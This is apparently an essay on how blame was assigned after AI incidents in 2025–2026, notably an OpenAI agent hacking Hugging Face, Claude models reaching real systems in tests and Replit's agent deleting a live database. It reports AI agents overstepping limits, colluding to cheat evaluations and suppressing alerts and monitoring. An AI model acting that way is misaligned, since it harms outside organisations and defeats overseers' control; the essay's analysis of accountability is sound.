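OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Bonta seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have indeed both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But a similar defence failed for the owners of the two tugs without radios, and no court has yet ruled on OpenAI's.

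Officials who blame missing safeguards can exaggerate too. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) refers to the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", although OpenAI's monitoring had raised the alarm on 27 June and staff had chosen to continue. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", but the model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI never intended to release it.

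Lawsuits about ChatGPT's effect on its users also focus on the company and its leadership. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, its chief executive, in June 2026 for allegedly ignoring safety warnings. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a private case whose claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. An engineer at OpenAI could agree with all of these accusations and still think that they concern her superiors' decisions.

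### Two causes at Anthropic

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case. A wider search of 481 million found no others.

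Anthropic first emphasised an ordinary mistake in the setup. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that a third party ran the misconfigured environment, which might reassure Anthropic's own engineers, although they could have checked the connection before starting the test.

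In September, Anthropic also published an assessment of the models' behaviour. It judged that the models had been misaligned because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* presents this as contradicting the July explanation.

Both explanations can be true. The models could not have reached anyone's systems without the internet connection, however reckless they were, but a more careful model might have noticed that the systems were real and stopped. An engineer who hears only about the misconfiguration may think the model needs no further work, and one who hears only about the model may not check the connection next time.

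A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports the second explanation. The testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online, so its behaviour did not depend on a misconfiguration. But the tests were different, so comparing them cannot show how much each cause contributed to Anthropic's four cases.

"Reckless" is also an odd word for a model, because it comes from a scale for judging people's fault. Anthropic applied it to Claude but attributed only a configuration error to the people who had set up the test, so the model got the more serious description. Yet Anthropic also trained the model, so both causes were partly the result of its employees' work.

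### When a company blames a person

Some companies blamed individuals. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the required review.

xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

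This is close to the malicious-actor framing, except that the culprit works for the company and may have meant well. It lets colleagues see the problem as one person's misconduct. But a company where one employee can change what a chatbot tells millions of people also has a weak review process. xAI seemed to accept this in May, when it promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

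After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed an update to the code around the chatbot and stressed that the underlying model was not the cause. If the May explanation had led employees to look for a rogue colleague, that would not have helped them catch a bad update.

A real incident in the same month closely resembled the case of the engineer and her customer's records. An agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it not to make any changes. The agent then wrote that it had panicked, and the press widely repeated this explanation, although an AI's statement about its own motives is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

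Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. Replit thus attributed the deletion to a practice its engineers could change and avoided blaming a well-known customer, which may have helped its business as well as its engineering.

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in an interruption to one of the company's cloud services the previous December. Amazon blamed "user error" rather than AI, saying that one of its engineers had used a role with broader permissions than expected. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

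Amazon's reply frames the failure almost entirely as negligence, and it may well be accurate. But Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to blame a careless engineer rather than a faulty product. If the permissions were too broad, whoever designed them was also responsible. An engineer who reads such an explanation might check her permissions, or might conclude that her employer will blame her whenever its agent fails.

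### Headlines and reports

Journalists described the Hugging Face break-in differently, even when they worked from the same material. After OpenAI's announcement in July, FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026) reported that the agent had gone rogue. DW attributed that description to OpenAI, although the Altman statement it quoted referred only to "a significant security incident". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) made the same event sound like a mishap.

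The technical reports in August gave journalists far more information about OpenAI's staff. Axios put the missed warning signs in its headline and included the on-call decision. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* led with the agents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) refers to a rogue AI in its headline, but the article also explains that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

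By November, "rogue" had become little more than a name for the event. The word appears in the headlines of CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) and Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), but both articles summarise the lawsuit as a complaint about missing safeguards. A reader would learn from the headlines that an agent had misbehaved, but would have to read one more sentence to learn that the state blamed the company.

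These few articles do not show which version most people saw, but they suggest that critics who count the word "rogue" in headlines may overestimate how often the press absolves companies of blame. OpenAI's engineers probably did not rely mainly on headlines to understand the event, because they had colleagues to ask.

### What staff said and what changed

Company leaders said little at first about who had done what. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the company's announcement because the investigation was continuing. OpenAI later signed its blog post with the company's name. Its two accounts mention an internal team, on-call staff and leaders, but do not name any of these people or quote them on their part in the events.

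By not naming the person who advised continuing the test, OpenAI may have spared them the public blame that the safety driver in the Uber crash received. Staff may also be more willing to report the next warning if they do not expect such blame. But without names, outsiders cannot tell whether the people involved felt responsible, or whether they thought the decision was reasonable at the time.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives investigators a better chance of finding out who had checked the test environment and what those people thought their job was. METR has access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

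Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems. The company paused some training, moved staff to safety and security work, and began to require monitoring of reasoning in the kinds of tests that had gone wrong. It also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

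OpenAI now expects responders who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule applies directly to the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. It shifts the burden of proof to staff who want to continue. NASA's managers made the opposite change on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, when they expected engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe.

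The rule makes stopping a test part of the responders' job, much as the password instruction made security part of the freelancers' job. OpenAI adopted it after a break-in that drew worldwide attention and several official inquiries, so the change cannot be credited to any particular description of the event. The rule also depends on alerts reaching someone, and according to Bonta, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.
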